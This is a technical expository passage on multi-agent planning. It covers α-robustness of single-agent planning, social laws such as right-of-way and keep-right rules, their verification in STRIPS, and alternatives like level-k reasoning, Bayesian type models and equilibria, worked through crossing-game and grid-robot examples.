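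Another option is to limit the total loss. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021) does this in a related two-agent problem. It uses linear programming to find the policy that is worst for the first agent among all those that give the second agent at least a chosen total reward. The method does not carry over directly, because here an agent judges its plan in the projection, but the harm occurs in the real game, where the same plan can lead to different states.

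### Reading the ratio

An α of 0.4 in the scraping game means that planning alone earns each car at least 4 points. A car can do much better without assuming anything about the other. Suppose A goes with probability 1/4 in each step until one of the cars has moved, then goes in the next step if B passed first. If B goes at once, A gets $\tfrac14 \times 4 + \tfrac34 \times 9 = 7.75$ on average. If B never goes, A gets about 7.69, and any other behaviour by B gives A an average between the two.

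Fernandez and colleagues argue that an agent with no coordinating rule can guarantee itself something only by preparing for the worst behaviour of everyone else. They say this cautious policy takes a lot of computation to find and secures nothing in some games. It does secure nothing in their grid, where two agents have to swap corners. In the scraping game, however, it secures nearly twice as much as planning in the projection, so a designer who can compute it should compare the two before relying on α.

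Research on the *price of anarchy* has run into a similar problem. This measure compares the total cost when selfish agents reach an equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) describes $N$ agents who all use the same resource at a cost of $N$ each, which makes their total cost twice the optimum. This is within the standard guarantee for such games, two and a half times the optimum, even though each agent could have secured a lower expected cost whatever the others did.

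The value of α also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. To make the original crossing game satisfy the assumption of positive rewards, we can add 100 points to every reward, including those in the steps after the game is over. No reward is then negative, every return rises by $100/(1-0.9) = 1{,}000$, and the optimal plans stay the same. $E$ is now 1,010 and $F$ is 900, so α ≈ 0.89, even though both cars are certain to crash.

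*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every cost can distort efficiency ratios without limit, and compares cost savings instead. In the crossing game, measuring returns from the worst possible one would give α = 0. A designer can also report the difference $E - F$, which is 110 points with or without the added constant.

The test does not depend on the units of reward, because multiplying all of one agent's rewards by the same positive number scales its $E$ and $F$ equally, and α never adds one agent's return to another's. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) points out that the usual price of anarchy can change when one player's utility is rescaled, even though the equilibria stay the same, because it adds up the utilities of different players.

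The definition of α for positive rewards doesn't work for costs. Fernandez and colleagues mention that a similar definition is possible for costs, but don't write it out. In their own experiments, agents lose points for every step and for collisions. Suppose an agent's return is −20 in its projection and −100 in the worst case. Then $F/E = 5$, and a worse outcome would give a higher ratio, so taking the smallest ratio over all agents would pick out the agent that suffers least. With α = 0.2, the definition would require a return of at least $0.2 \times (-20) = -4$, which is better than the agent can do alone.

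For costs, the fraction therefore has to be inverted to $E/F$. It is 0.2 in this example, so the agent's cost is at most $20/0.2 = 100$. The values of α that Fernandez and colleagues plot lie between 0 and 1, which fits $E/F$ and not $F/E$, but they never state the change. The lower bound for approximate solutions becomes $\overline{E}_i/\underline{F}_i$, the lowest possible cost in the projection divided by the highest possible cost in the real game. When an agent's rewards can be both positive and negative, neither fraction works reliably.

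### Agents outside the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if every agent follows an optimal policy of its own projection, with the same defaults the designer used. A car whose planner assumes that others will go has a different projection from one that assumes they will wait, so its actions may not be in the set computed for it. A human driver doesn't solve a projection. If two robots keep to separate lanes because that is the only optimal plan for each, α is 1, but a person who changes lanes can still hit one of them.

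A more capable planner can also break the assumption. In the scraping game, a car that predicts the other will go at once gets 9 by waiting and only 4 by going. The plans that α describes are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and the owner of a car has a reason to install a different planner. A car that learns from experience may learn to wait without a new planner. The other car would then benefit from having the crossing to itself, but the calculation of α doesn't cover what either car does while learning.

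*A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) describes a similar gap in work on social laws, where researchers have usually assumed that every agent obeys unconditionally. α-robustness under a social law requires agents both to obey the law and to plan optimally in the projection.

An agent can invalidate the result even by breaking down and doing nothing, which is what the others assumed it would do. Suppose robots B and C each hold one end of a long board beside A's path. If both stand still, the path is clear and A gets its full $E$. If both walk on as planned, the path is also clear, so A's $F$ equals its $E$. But if C's battery fails and only B walks on, the board swings across the path. Neither value covers this mixture, because $E$ is calculated with all the others following their defaults and $F$ with all of them following their plans.

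To include such failures in the worst-case MDP, the designer can simply add C's default action to C's set in every state. $F$ then covers every mixture of walking and standing still. For a human driver, the designer could add every action that a person might plausibly take. Each addition makes the guarantee cover more behaviour but usually lowers the guaranteed value. If the other agents' sets contain all their actions, $F$ is what agent $i$'s plan earns against the worst possible behaviour.

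Theorem 1 also assumes that every agent sees the full state. A robot that can't see around a corner may choose an action that isn't optimal for the true state, and the worst-case MDP would omit that action. Allowing for partial views would make the problem far harder. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the time needed to solve an MDP grows polynomially with its size, but grows essentially doubly exponentially when several agents share a reward and have only partial views.

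### The size of the test

The planner for one agent considers only that agent's actions, but the worst-case MDP uses joint actions. Its action sets are small if few of each agent's actions tie for optimal. If each of ten robots has two optimal moves in some state, the controller chooses among $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ joint actions there, compared with almost ten million in the full game. If every robot has only one optimal move in every state, solving the MDP amounts to evaluating a single joint policy. If a badly chosen default makes every policy in the projection worthless, all actions tie and the worst-case MDP is as large as the full game.

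The number of states does not shrink. Ten robots on 100 cells still have $10^{20}$ joint positions, and the designer has to solve one worst-case MDP for each robot.

Often only a small fraction of these states matters, because the controller can reach only those that follow from the start through optimal actions. With a single starting state, no ties and no chance, there is one sequence of states. The designer can find $F$ by simulating that sequence once and solving each robot's projection from the current positions at every step. Ties between optimal actions can quickly increase the number of reachable states. A robot that crosses a ten-by-ten grid from corner to corner can be in any of ten cells after nine steps. If ten robots each have ten possible positions at some step, there can be $10^{10}$ joint positions at that step alone. Chance also increases the number of reachable states when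 robots can slip into neighbouring cells.

The computation is also easier if the agents hardly affect each other. If robots in separate buildings can't influence each other's movements or rewards, the designer can test each building on its own. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2021) defines a number δ that measures how far a system's transitions are from this kind of independence. At δ = 0, no agent's movements depend on the others' states or actions. Because δ describes the transitions and not the agents' plans, it can be large even when α is 1, as with two robots that could collide but have no reason to leave their lanes.

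## Setting rules so that planning alone works

When α is low, the problem comes from how the agents' plans interact, so a better planner for one agent may not help. A designer who controls the environment can instead change the game by imposing a *social law*, which forbids certain actions in certain states before any agent starts to plan, so that each agent loses little or nothing by ignoring the others. For example, if every robot in a warehouse has to keep to the right of the aisle, no robot needs to predict what oncoming robots will do.

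### Two demands on a law

Fernandez and colleagues trace the idea to two papers by Shoham and Tennenholtz, *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). The 1995 paper credits an earlier report by Moses and Tennenholtz with making the idea explicit.

Shoham and Tennenholtz had in mind Stanford's plan to fill a new building with a hundred or so mobile robots, with members of the department each programming their own. No single programmer could realistically control them all, and adding a robot would have meant reprogramming the rest. The robots could instead have settled each conflict as it arose, by negotiating or by asking a central controller, but with so many robots they might have had to negotiate at every step. A rule such as keep-right prevents a whole class of conflicts and still lets each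 programmer choose their robot's route.

*Artificial Social Systems* (Moses and Tennenholtz, 1995) sets two requirements for a law. First, as long as every agent obeys it, the world must stay within a set of acceptable states, such as those without collisions. Second, each agent must always have a legal plan for reaching any acceptable goal, whatever legal actions the others take. A law that forbids all movement would prevent collisions, but it fails the second requirement because agents could not reach goals that require moving.

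Laws can fail the second demand less obviously. Karpas and colleagues describe a junction where a car may enter only if the crossing road is free. The law prevents every collision, but two cars that arrive together wait for each other forever. The same deadlock occurred in the crossing game when each car assumed the other would go, but here the law makes them wait. Giving one road priority solves the problem.

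Moses and Tennenholtz also require that an agent always has at least one legal action and can tell which of its actions are legal. A right-of-way rule therefore doesn't work for a car that can't see the other road.

Robots with no sensors can still follow some laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz consider robots on an $n$ by $n$ grid. If all of them move constantly around one fixed circuit through every cell, they never collide. But the circuit is $n^2$ steps long, so on a ten-by-ten grid a robot may need 99 steps to reach the cell right behind it.

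Another of their laws gives the robots more choice. Each robot sets out from a cell next to the bottom right corner and takes any shortest route to the top left corner that stays out of the top row until the last step, so it can choose one through the cells it needs to visit. It then returns along the top and right edges. Two robots on different routes can't collide, because every step brings both one cell closer to the top left corner and the one that set out first stays closer. The round trip takes $4n-4$ steps, or 36 on the ten-by-ten grid, and the robots also need no sensors.

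If the robots can see neighbouring cells and are few compared with the width of the grid, a more elaborate system of one-way streets works even better. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that under this system, a trip that would take $t$ steps on an empty grid takes at most about $t + 2n$ steps.

They designed these laws by hand. In their general model, finding a law that meets both demands is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Moses and Tennenholtz prove a similar result, but point out that a computer can quickly check a proposed law together with the agents' plans, so a designer can work by trial and error. The designer also has far more time before the agents start than an agent has in the middle of a conflict.

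### A right-of-way law at the crossing

Fernandez and colleagues treat a social law $l$ as a transformation of a stochastic game $\Pi$ into a new game $\Pi^l$ that restricts the agents. In the crossing game, suppose the law forbids car B to go while car A is Before. The cars can then crash only if B breaks the law.

At the start, B's only legal action is Wait, so its default there has to be Wait. A can legally take either action, so the designer has to pick its default.

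Suppose A's default is Go. In A's projection, B waits, so A goes at once and expects 10. In B's projection, A goes in the first step and B follows in the second, so B expects 9. Both cars get what they expect, and α = 1.

Now suppose A's default is still Wait. In B's projection, A never moves, so B is never allowed to go and $E = 0$ for B. In the real game, A goes at once and B gets 9. The ratio $F/E$ is undefined, and the guarantee does not assure B any reward. A designer who relied on it would conclude that the law takes away B's whole reward. The law and the defaults therefore have to be compatible.

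| Law | A's default | B's default | A expects | B expects | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | Wait | 10 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| None | Go | Wait | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| B gives way | Wait | Wait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B gives way | Go | Wait | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The cars do just as well without the law if their planners use the right defaults, including Go as A's default in B's planner. If B's manufacturer chose Wait instead, both cars would go and crash. Under the law, B waits whatever its planner assumes, so A gets its 10 points as long as B obeys.

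B's 9 points are less secure, because the law doesn't require A to go. A has a good reason to go, since it can earn at most 9 by waiting. But if A breaks down before the crossing, B has to wait forever. Requiring A to go would not prevent this, because a broken-down car can't move.

Matching the default to the law also works in the two-by-two grid, where a noop default made $E$ zero for both agents. Fernandez and colleagues' law allows only clockwise moves, which leaves one move in each cell. If the default is also to move clockwise, each agent's projection contains the route the other will take. $E$ is then positive and α = 1. A counterclockwise law would work equally well, as long as both agents get the same one.

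### Checking a law in STRIPS

Karpas and colleagues encode a law as a set of changes to a STRIPS planning problem. A keep-right law, for example, deletes every action that drives a car on the left. A law can also specify which preconditions agents wait for, such as a green light.

They define two standards for a law. It is *rationally robust* if all agents reach their goals whatever valid plans they choose in their own projections, and in whatever order the scheduler carries out their actions. It is *adversarially robust* if each agent reaches its goal even when all the others only try to stop it through legal actions. A right-of-way law can meet only the rational standard, because a hostile driver with priority can stop at the junction and keep the other car waiting. Even the rational standard is stricter than α-robustness in one respect, because the law has to work for every valid plan,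 including plans that are not optimal.

To verify rational robustness, Karpas and colleagues search for a counterexample, which is a set of plans that each work alone but fail when the agents carry them out together. Their program makes one copy of all the facts for each agent, and one more for the world the agents share. An agent's action always takes effect in the agent's own copy, where no other agent acts. In the shared copy, it succeeds only if its preconditions hold there too. An ordinary planner then looks for a sequence of actions in which every agent reaches its goal in its own copy, but in the shared copy some action fails or some agent waits for a fact that never becomes true.

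For two cars at a junction without a law, such a sequence starts with A driving onto the junction, then B doing the same. B's move is valid in B's copy, where the junction is empty, but in the shared copy A is already there. Karpas and colleagues prove that if each agent can reach its goal alone, a law is rationally robust exactly when no such sequence exists.

The same program can test adversarial robustness. For each agent in turn, Karpas and colleagues merge all the others into a single opponent. This opponent's goal is true from the start, so any legal sequence of actions is a valid plan for it.

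They demonstrated the method on a four-way intersection where every car drives straight on:

1. With no law, the planner finds a crash.
2. If cars wait until the location ahead is clear, it finds a deadlock. Four cars can each occupy one corner of the intersection and wait for the next corner.
3. If cars also yield to a car on their right, it finds another deadlock, with one car waiting at each of the four entrances.
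4. If only the cars from the north and south yield, and no car enters while the intersection is blocked, it finds no counterexample.

Each run took a fraction of a second. In this example, each car first has to arrive through an action of its own, so in any one car's projection no other car ever arrives and it never has to yield. Otherwise, yielding could have caused the same difficulty as at the crossing, because a car that yields to another stationary car never gets to drive in its own projection, and STRIPS has no default policies that could prevent this.

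On larger problems, the planner solved 63 of 66 benchmark instances within the five-minute limit, 47 of them in under a second. These instances came without a social law, so the planner probably had many conflicts to find and needed only one. To prove a law robust, it has to rule out every possible conflict, which can take much longer. Karpas and colleagues report such a proof only for the intersection, which is a small problem.

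### Other agents and automatic design

Nir and Karpas later extended this method to robots that act in continuous time, according to Fernandez and colleagues. *Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2023) adds numeric variables, which can represent quantities such as fuel. With these variables, a law is still robust exactly when the search for a counterexample has no solution.

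*Automated verification of social law robustness for reactive agents* (Tuisov and Karpas, 2020) considers agents that change their plans while acting. Such agents can enter a *livelock*, in which they keep acting but make no progress because each replans in the same way in response to the others. The two robots that repeatedly veered apart and then returned to a collision course were in a livelock.

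Other researchers have automated the design of laws as well as the checking. *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives an algorithm that produces useful laws for grids with obstacles anywhere, provided the grid is 2-connected, meaning that blocking any single cell would not cut the rest in two. *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) describes a more general method, which searches through possible laws and tests each with the verification program until one passes. When a law fails, the counterexample guides the search, because a new restriction can prevent the conflict it shows only by affecting an action in that conflict.

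Fernandez and colleagues intend to adapt this search to stochastic games. They expect it to be harder to narrow down there, because a worst-case policy covers every possible chance outcome. The search would have to consider every action in that policy, including those agents would rarely take.

### Laws on a grid

In their experiments, Fernandez and colleagues used grids with two rows and $n$ columns. Two agents drop in at their starting cells and have to reach their goals, at a cost of 1 point per step and 100 for a collision. Each move succeeds with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent slips into a different neighbouring cell. When moves never fail ($p = 1$), the results are:

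| Task | First agent | Second agent | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lanes | North-west to north-east | South-west to south-east | 1 |
| Opposite lanes | North-west to north-east | South-east to south-west | 1 |
| Switched corners | North-west to south-east | South-east to north-west | Low |
| Switched corners with a clockwise law | North-west to south-east | South-east to north-west | 1 |

In the first two tasks, each agent's only best route is straight along its own lane. To switch corners, an agent has to change rows once, and it can do so in any of the $n$ columns without making the route longer. When $n$ is even and both agents follow shortest routes, they are in the same cell after $n/2$ moves if exactly one of them has changed rows by then, which happens for half of all pairs of shortest routes.

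The clockwise law requires agents to change rows at the last possible column. Neither agent has changed rows by the halfway point, so they pass each other in separate rows. Because the required route is one of the shortest, the law raises α to 1 without changing $E$.

Fernandez and colleagues attribute the low α without the clockwise law to the many equally good routes. The default may also contribute. If agents stay put by default after dropping in, each one permanently blocks the other's goal in the other's projection, so even moves that lead nowhere count as optimal. The agents can then run into each other in many more ways in the worst-case MDP. The clockwise law also prevents this, because it leaves only one legal move in each cell.

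When moves can fail, α is below 1 in all four cases, even with the clockwise law. In its projection, an agent that slips into the other lane finds that lane empty and loses only a little time, but in the real game the other agent may be there. A law can't forbid slipping, but it can forbid the actions that risk it.

Fernandez and colleagues tried such a law on a second version of the grid, where agents can move fast or slowly. An agent loses 1 point for a fast move, which can slip, and 2 points for a slow move, which always succeeds. If the law requires every agent to move slowly, α is 1 for parallel lanes, opposite lanes and clockwise switching, whatever the value of $p$.

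But slow moves lower the return, so a high α is not enough to justify the law. Fernandez and colleagues therefore compare the return that each law guarantees, $\alpha_l E_i^l$. A law with α = 1 and $E = 40$ guarantees 40 points, while one with α = 0.6 and $E = 80$ guarantees 48, so the second is better even though the agents interfere with each other more. Their example of a law that is safe but lowers the return is a top speed of 10 miles per hour for driverless cars.

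For costs, the corresponding guarantee is the highest cost that an agent may have to pay. When fast moves can slip, with $p$ at 0.6 or 0.8, the slow-driving law changes this cost as follows:

| Task | Guaranteed cost under the slow-driving law |
|---|---|
| Parallel lanes | The same |
| Opposite lanes | Lower |
| Switched corners with the clockwise law | Lower on short grids, higher on long ones |
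| Switched corners without the clockwise law | Higher |

When fast moves never slip, the law only adds to the cost.

In parallel lanes, the law probably makes no difference because the agents drive slowly anyway. They enter side by side, where a fast move could slip into the other agent. In its projection, each agent expects to leave the other behind after one slow step and then speed up. But the agents move forward together, so each faces the same risk again and chooses a slow move at every step.

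In opposite lanes, the agents start far apart and pass each other midway. Just before they pass, they are in diagonally adjacent cells, and each is about to move into the cell next to the other. An agent that moves fast can slip into the cell the other is entering and cause a collision. If it assumes that the other will stay still, it misses this risk, because a slip can't take it diagonally. The slow-driving law removes the risk, which the projection leaves out.

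In clockwise switching, the agents also pass only once, however long the grid is, while the added penalty for driving slowly grows with every column. This would explain why the slow-driving law is worthwhile only on short grids. Without the clockwise law, the agents can collide even if no move slips, so driving slowly does not improve α. Fernandez and colleagues suggest trying a law under which agents slow down only when another agent is nearby.

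### When agents break the law

These guarantees hold only if every agent obeys the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how vulnerable a society with such laws would be to rogue agents, and Moses and Tennenholtz called incentives to cooperate one of the most challenging subjects for future work.

Some laws need little enforcement because they select one of the game's equilibria, so no agent gains by breaking them alone. At the crossing, if B expects A to go, B would get −100 instead of 9 by breaking the law. But on a grid where fast moves never slip, an agent has a reason to break the slow-driving law even if everyone else obeys, because driving fast halves the reward it loses on each move.

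Agents can also break a law by accident, for instance when a message fails to arrive. In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) call compliance one of the most important issues for such laws and one of the most ignored. They study three ways to describe how much compliance a law needs: identifying the sets of agents whose obedience is necessary or sufficient, giving the proportion of the population that must obey, and, most generally, expressing the condition as a logical formula. Fernandez and colleagues also describe *k-robustness*, which measures whether a system still works when a certain number of agents disobey.

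The right-of-way law fails if B violates it even once. If B breaks it in more than about 6 per cent of steps, A does better to give up its priority and wait. Other laws can tolerate some violations. Suppose two robots meeting in a corridor must be a metre apart sideways to pass. If the law tells each to move half a metre to its right, they collide if one drives straight on instead. If it tells each to move a full metre, they still pass safely in that case, but both take a longer detour and the corridor must be wider.

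Which agents disobey can matter more than how many. At the crossing, the law restricts only B, so a designer with a limited monitoring budget should spend it all on B. The reason for a violation may matter too. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring behaviour separately from assessing why an agent disobeyed. Their scheme penalises some violations but also treats them as a sign that the rule may need reform, while trolls are penalised and have no say in reforms.

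If one company or regulator can install the same rules in every vehicle, it can try to prove that those rules are safe. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) does this for cars on a simulated road network with traffic lights at every intersection. In its protocol, cars further ahead on a road choose their actions first. Before moving, each car makes sure that it and every other car will still have room to brake to a stop. When cars want to change lanes in conflicting ways, the one that has gone longest without making progress wins. The protocol breaks ties by ID number, so exactly one car wins even when two are in mirrored positions.

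Cai and colleagues prove that if every car starts with enough room to stop and all follow the protocol, no two cars ever collide. Their proof that every car eventually reaches its destination also requires light traffic, because cars can fill a loop of roads so that none of them can move. If $M$ is the number of cells in the smallest loop, not counting intersections, the whole network must contain fewer than $M-1$ cars. A city whose smallest loop has 40 cells could have at most 38 cars, however large the city. Cai and colleagues call this condition conservative because it allows for the worst possible placement of cars and destinations.

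They also ran simulations with more cars than the condition allows, with 100 runs of 250 steps on each of three maps. No cars collided and no deadlock occurred. On average, 77 per cent of the cars reached their destinations on a straight road, 36 per cent on a small city grid and 43 per cent on a larger one. New cars entered throughout the runs, so some of those that didn't arrive may have run out of time.

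Both proofs assume that communication never fails and that every road user is a car of the same type running the protocol. Cai and colleagues leave imperfect sensors, pedestrians and cyclists to future work. A human driver who changed lanes without asking could invalidate the reasoning, because the car behind might no longer have room to stop.

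## Planning with the other agents in the model

A social law works only for agents that someone can make follow it. A delivery robot on a pavement or a driverless car among human drivers meets many agents that no one can control in this way. If planning in the projection is unsafe there, the planner needs a better model of what the other agents will do. Each method of building one takes more computation and can still fail, often because the other agent uses the same method.

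### Assuming that the others plan alone

If A knows that B plans in its projection, A can work out B's plan and respond to it. *Level-k reasoning* repeats this step. It starts from a simple policy, called level 0, and defines level $k$ as the best response to level $k-1$. With "always wait" as level 0, the levels in the crossing game are:

| Level | Assumes that the other car | Plan |
|---|---|---|
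| 0 | – | Always wait |
| 1 | always waits | Go |
| 2 | goes at once | Wait until the other has passed |
| 3 | waits until the other has passed | Go |
| 4 | goes at once | Wait until the other has passed |

A level-1 car solves its projection with Wait as the default. A level-2 car lets it pass and collects 9 points a step later. Higher levels alternate between these two plans, so two cars crash if both their levels are odd and deadlock if both are even. If a fraction $s$ of all cars is at odd levels, two cars chosen at random pass each other with probability $2s(1-s)$, which is never more than one half, however high their levels are.

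Nan Li and colleagues used level-k drivers in traffic simulations in 2018, but the general theory of such nested reasoning is older. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005), Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the levels from the bottom up, and the lowest level already includes agents that plan optimally while treating everyone else as noise. They point out that an agent at any finite level can fail to predict a more sophisticated one. Removing the limit doesn't help, because a perfectly optimal agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself, which leads to an impossibility result that they compare to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

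### Keeping several hypotheses

A planner doesn't have to bet on one level. It can list several possible policies for the other agent, called *types*, give each a probability, and update the probabilities as it watches. If the other agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule changes the probability $b(k)$ of type $k$ to

$$b'(k) = \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)\, b(k)}{\sum_{l} \pi_l(a \mid s)\, b(l)}$$

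where $\pi_k(a \mid s)$ is the probability that type $k$ takes this action. Types that predicted the action well gain probability, and types that ruled it out drop to zero.

Suppose A believes that B goes immediately with probability $r$ and otherwise waits until A has passed. Going immediately is worth $10 - 110r$ to A. A can instead wait one step and watch. If B goes, A follows. If B waits, A knows that B is the patient type and goes in the next step. Either way, A gets 9 points, so A should go immediately only if $r$ is below $1/110$, or about 0.9 per cent.

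An exact planner finds this by treating the other agent's type as a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Solving the POMDP exactly is feasible only for tiny problems, so *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) sets out a range of approximations. One of them solves an ordinary MDP in which the current belief never changes, then solves a new one after each observation. At $r = 0.03$, this planner would expect B to go with probability 3 per cent at every future step. It would value waiting for B at only about 2.1 points and going at 6.7, so it would go. It misses the 9 points from watching because its model doesn't include the fact that it will learn from what it observes.

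Another approximation computes the best plan against each type separately, then averages the values of each action over the types. At the crossing, this gives 9 for waiting and $10 - 110r$ for going, both of which are correct. In general the method overestimates values, because it assumes that the agent will know the types from the next step on, and so it assigns no value to gathering information. It also needs one MDP for every combination of types. In Zhu and Lin's largest test, each of 49 opponents has 818 possible types, which makes more than $10^{142}$ combinations.

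If both cars watch for a step before they decide, each sees the other waiting, concludes that it is the patient type, and goes. They crash one step later, for −90 points each. Both updated their beliefs correctly, but neither had the true type, a car that watches and then goes, on its list, and Bayes' rule can't give probability to a type that isn't on the list. If A adds this type, it has to watch for longer, and B may do the same.

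Zhu and Lin assume that the other agents' policies depend only on the current state, and acknowledge that this is a strong assumption because it excludes agents that learn. Their companion study, *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025), covers agents with memory. If the others' policies depend on the last $K$ steps, a best response needs at most those $K$ steps. But if the opponent's policy is drawn at random from several such policies, the best response may need unlimited memory, and computing it is hard. An early move can remain useful evidence of which policy the opponent is using for the rest of the game, so the planner can't always discard it.

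### Beliefs about beliefs

The types above are fixed rules. In an *interactive POMDP*, the model of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, a type can be a planner with goals and beliefs, including beliefs about the first agent. The planner tracks both the physical state and what the other agent probably believes about it.

They illustrate this with two agents who each face the same two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. An agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for opening the prize's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. An agent that listens hears growling from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random again, so earlier growls no longer help to locate it. The agents can't see each other's moves, but an agent that is listening usually hears a creak when the other opens a door.

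A simple planner treats the other agent as noise that opens each door with a fixed probability of 10 per cent per step. The interactive planner assumes that the other agent also needs to listen before it knows enough to open a door. In one example with two steps left, the interactive planner gives a probability of about 97 per cent that the other agent will listen, so the growls the planner has heard probably still indicate where the tiger is. If the planner hears a creak, it expects the other agent to start listening again, which gives the planner time to gather new evidence.

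With one step left, the two planners do equally well. With two or three steps left, the interactive planner has the higher expected return, though still less than an agent alone with the tiger would have. These values are calculated for an opponent that behaves exactly as the model assumes, so they show the benefit of a correct model but not how the planner performs when its model is wrong.

The computation required grows quickly with the depth of nesting. If the planner considers $M$ models at every level, solving the problem at level $l$ requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call good approximations crucial for moving beyond toy problems.

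### Counting on a response

A planner can also choose an action for its effect on the other agents. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues applied this idea to driverless cars, modelling a human driver as someone who picks the best reply to the car's plan. In their simulations, the car merged in front of a human driver to make them slow down, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first.

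Suppose A can edge into the crossing before B chooses. If B sees this, B's best reply is to wait, and A gets 10 points. If B fails to react with probability $q$, A's expected score is $10 - 110q$. A gets 9 points by letting B go first, so A should push ahead only if $q$ is below $1/110$. Going first gains A only one point here, which is little reason to rely on B noticing. The gain is larger in the dense traffic that Isele simulated, where a car that waits for a gap may never get in.

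This method needs a forecast of B for each plan that A considers. With five actions per step and a plan of five steps, A has 3,125 plans, each with its own best reply from B. Practical planners search this set selectively, but they still need far more computation than a planner with one forecast. If both cars plan this way, each may edge forward because it expects the other to give way.

### Computing an equilibrium

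In an equilibrium, every agent forecasts the others correctly. Finding one for $n$ agents is computationally difficult because a planner has to solve $n$ Bellman equations at once, each containing the other agents' policies. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also object to using an equilibrium as a plan because a game may have several, with no clear way to choose between them, and because an equilibrium doesn't specify what to do if the others don't follow it.

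The crossing game shows how serious the first objection is. If each car computes the equilibrium in which A goes first and the one in which B does, and picks between them by tossing its own coin, they choose the same one half the time. In a quarter of cases both go and crash, and in another quarter both wait for ever. The average result is

$$\tfrac14(10 + 9 - 100 + 0) = -20.25$$

for each car, although both have solved the game perfectly.

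In the third equilibrium, the cars choose at random in the same way, so they don't have to agree on an order, but it is worth only about 3.48 points to each car.

Memory adds further equilibria. Zhu and Lin's study of constant-memory strategies proves that for any memory length there is an equilibrium in which all agents use memories of that length, and that it remains an equilibrium when agents can remember more. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents without memory always defect in equilibrium, while agents that remember one move can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last action. Cars that meet at the same crossing every morning could likewise take turns. Such equilibria can be better for everyone, but the cars then have to agree on one from an even larger set.

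An equilibrium can also be less safe than the agents would like. Li and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Path Planning Games*, simulated two or three agents that each weigh their travel time against the risk of a collision. They compared equilibria with the plans that minimise the sum of all the agents' costs. The total costs were often close, but in equilibrium the agents generally arrived sooner and accepted a higher risk. The difference was largest when two agents moved towards each other or side by side. Li and Vorobeychik explain that each agent ignores the loss a crash causes to the agent it hits. They plot a safety margin derived from a bound on the collision probability, so their results don't show how many more crashes would occur.

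The same effect appears on a small scale at the crossing. If both cars go with the same probability $p$ in each step until one has moved, each gets on average

$$\frac{19p - 119p^2}{0.1 + 1.8p - 0.9p^2}$$

This is highest at $p \approx 0.055$, slightly below the equilibrium probability of 0.059. Both cars would gain if both were a little more patient, and they would crash in 2.8 instead of 3.1 per cent of games. But if A becomes more patient, B does best to go at once.

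An equilibrium planner did well in another comparison. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (Ren, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of three cars arriving at an intersection together, with 100 runs for each of two planners. Both planners had to keep the estimated risk of breaking a safety constraint below 5 per cent.

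| | Equilibrium planner | Single-agent planner |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, all three cars | 105.4 | 125.4 |
| Time until all have arrived | 4.8 s | 9.6 s |
| Runs with a collision | 2% | 0% |
| Computation | 3.61 s, once in advance | 1.33 s at every step |

The single-agent planner predicted that the other two cars would follow fixed paths, with some random error, and waited for them to pass. The equilibrium planner's car crossed first. Each planner had only 100 runs, so the difference between two collisions and none could easily be chance, and the clearest difference is in speed.

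Better forecasting explains only part of that difference. The equilibrium planner steered all three cars and knew the costs of each, while the single-agent planner steered one. Ren and colleagues describe their method as a central planner that can't handle incomplete information or failed communication. They also ran it 50 times on small real robots without a collision. Computation time is a weaker argument for single-agent planning than one might expect, because the equilibrium planner computed a complete policy in advance, whereas the single-agent planner had to replan every 0.2 seconds and each replan took more than six times that long.

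### Planning for the worst

If A has no reliable model of B, it can look for the policy with the best guaranteed result. A policy without randomness guarantees nothing at the crossing, because B may go in the same step as A, or may never move if A waits for it.

Suppose instead that A goes with probability $p$ in every step until one of the cars has moved. If B goes at once, A gets $-100p + 9(1-p) = 9 - 109p$ on average. If B never goes, A gets $10p/(0.1 + 0.9p)$ on average. The first value falls as $p$ increases and the second rises, so A's guaranteed average is highest where they are equal, at $p \approx 0.051$. A then averages about 3.48 points whatever B does.

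This is the same 3.48 that each car gets in the equilibrium with random choices. In equilibrium, B's probability makes A's two actions equally good for A, while in the worst-case policy, A's own probability makes B's two actions equally bad for A. Both calculations balance the same four payoffs, and with two actions each they give the same value. In this game, the equilibrium therefore gives A no more than it can guarantee by itself. The equilibrium policy also protects A less, because a car that uses it gets only about 2.5 points if the other goes at once.

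| A's policy | If B waits until A has passed | If B goes at once | If B has the same policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Wait until B has passed | 0 | 9 | 0 |
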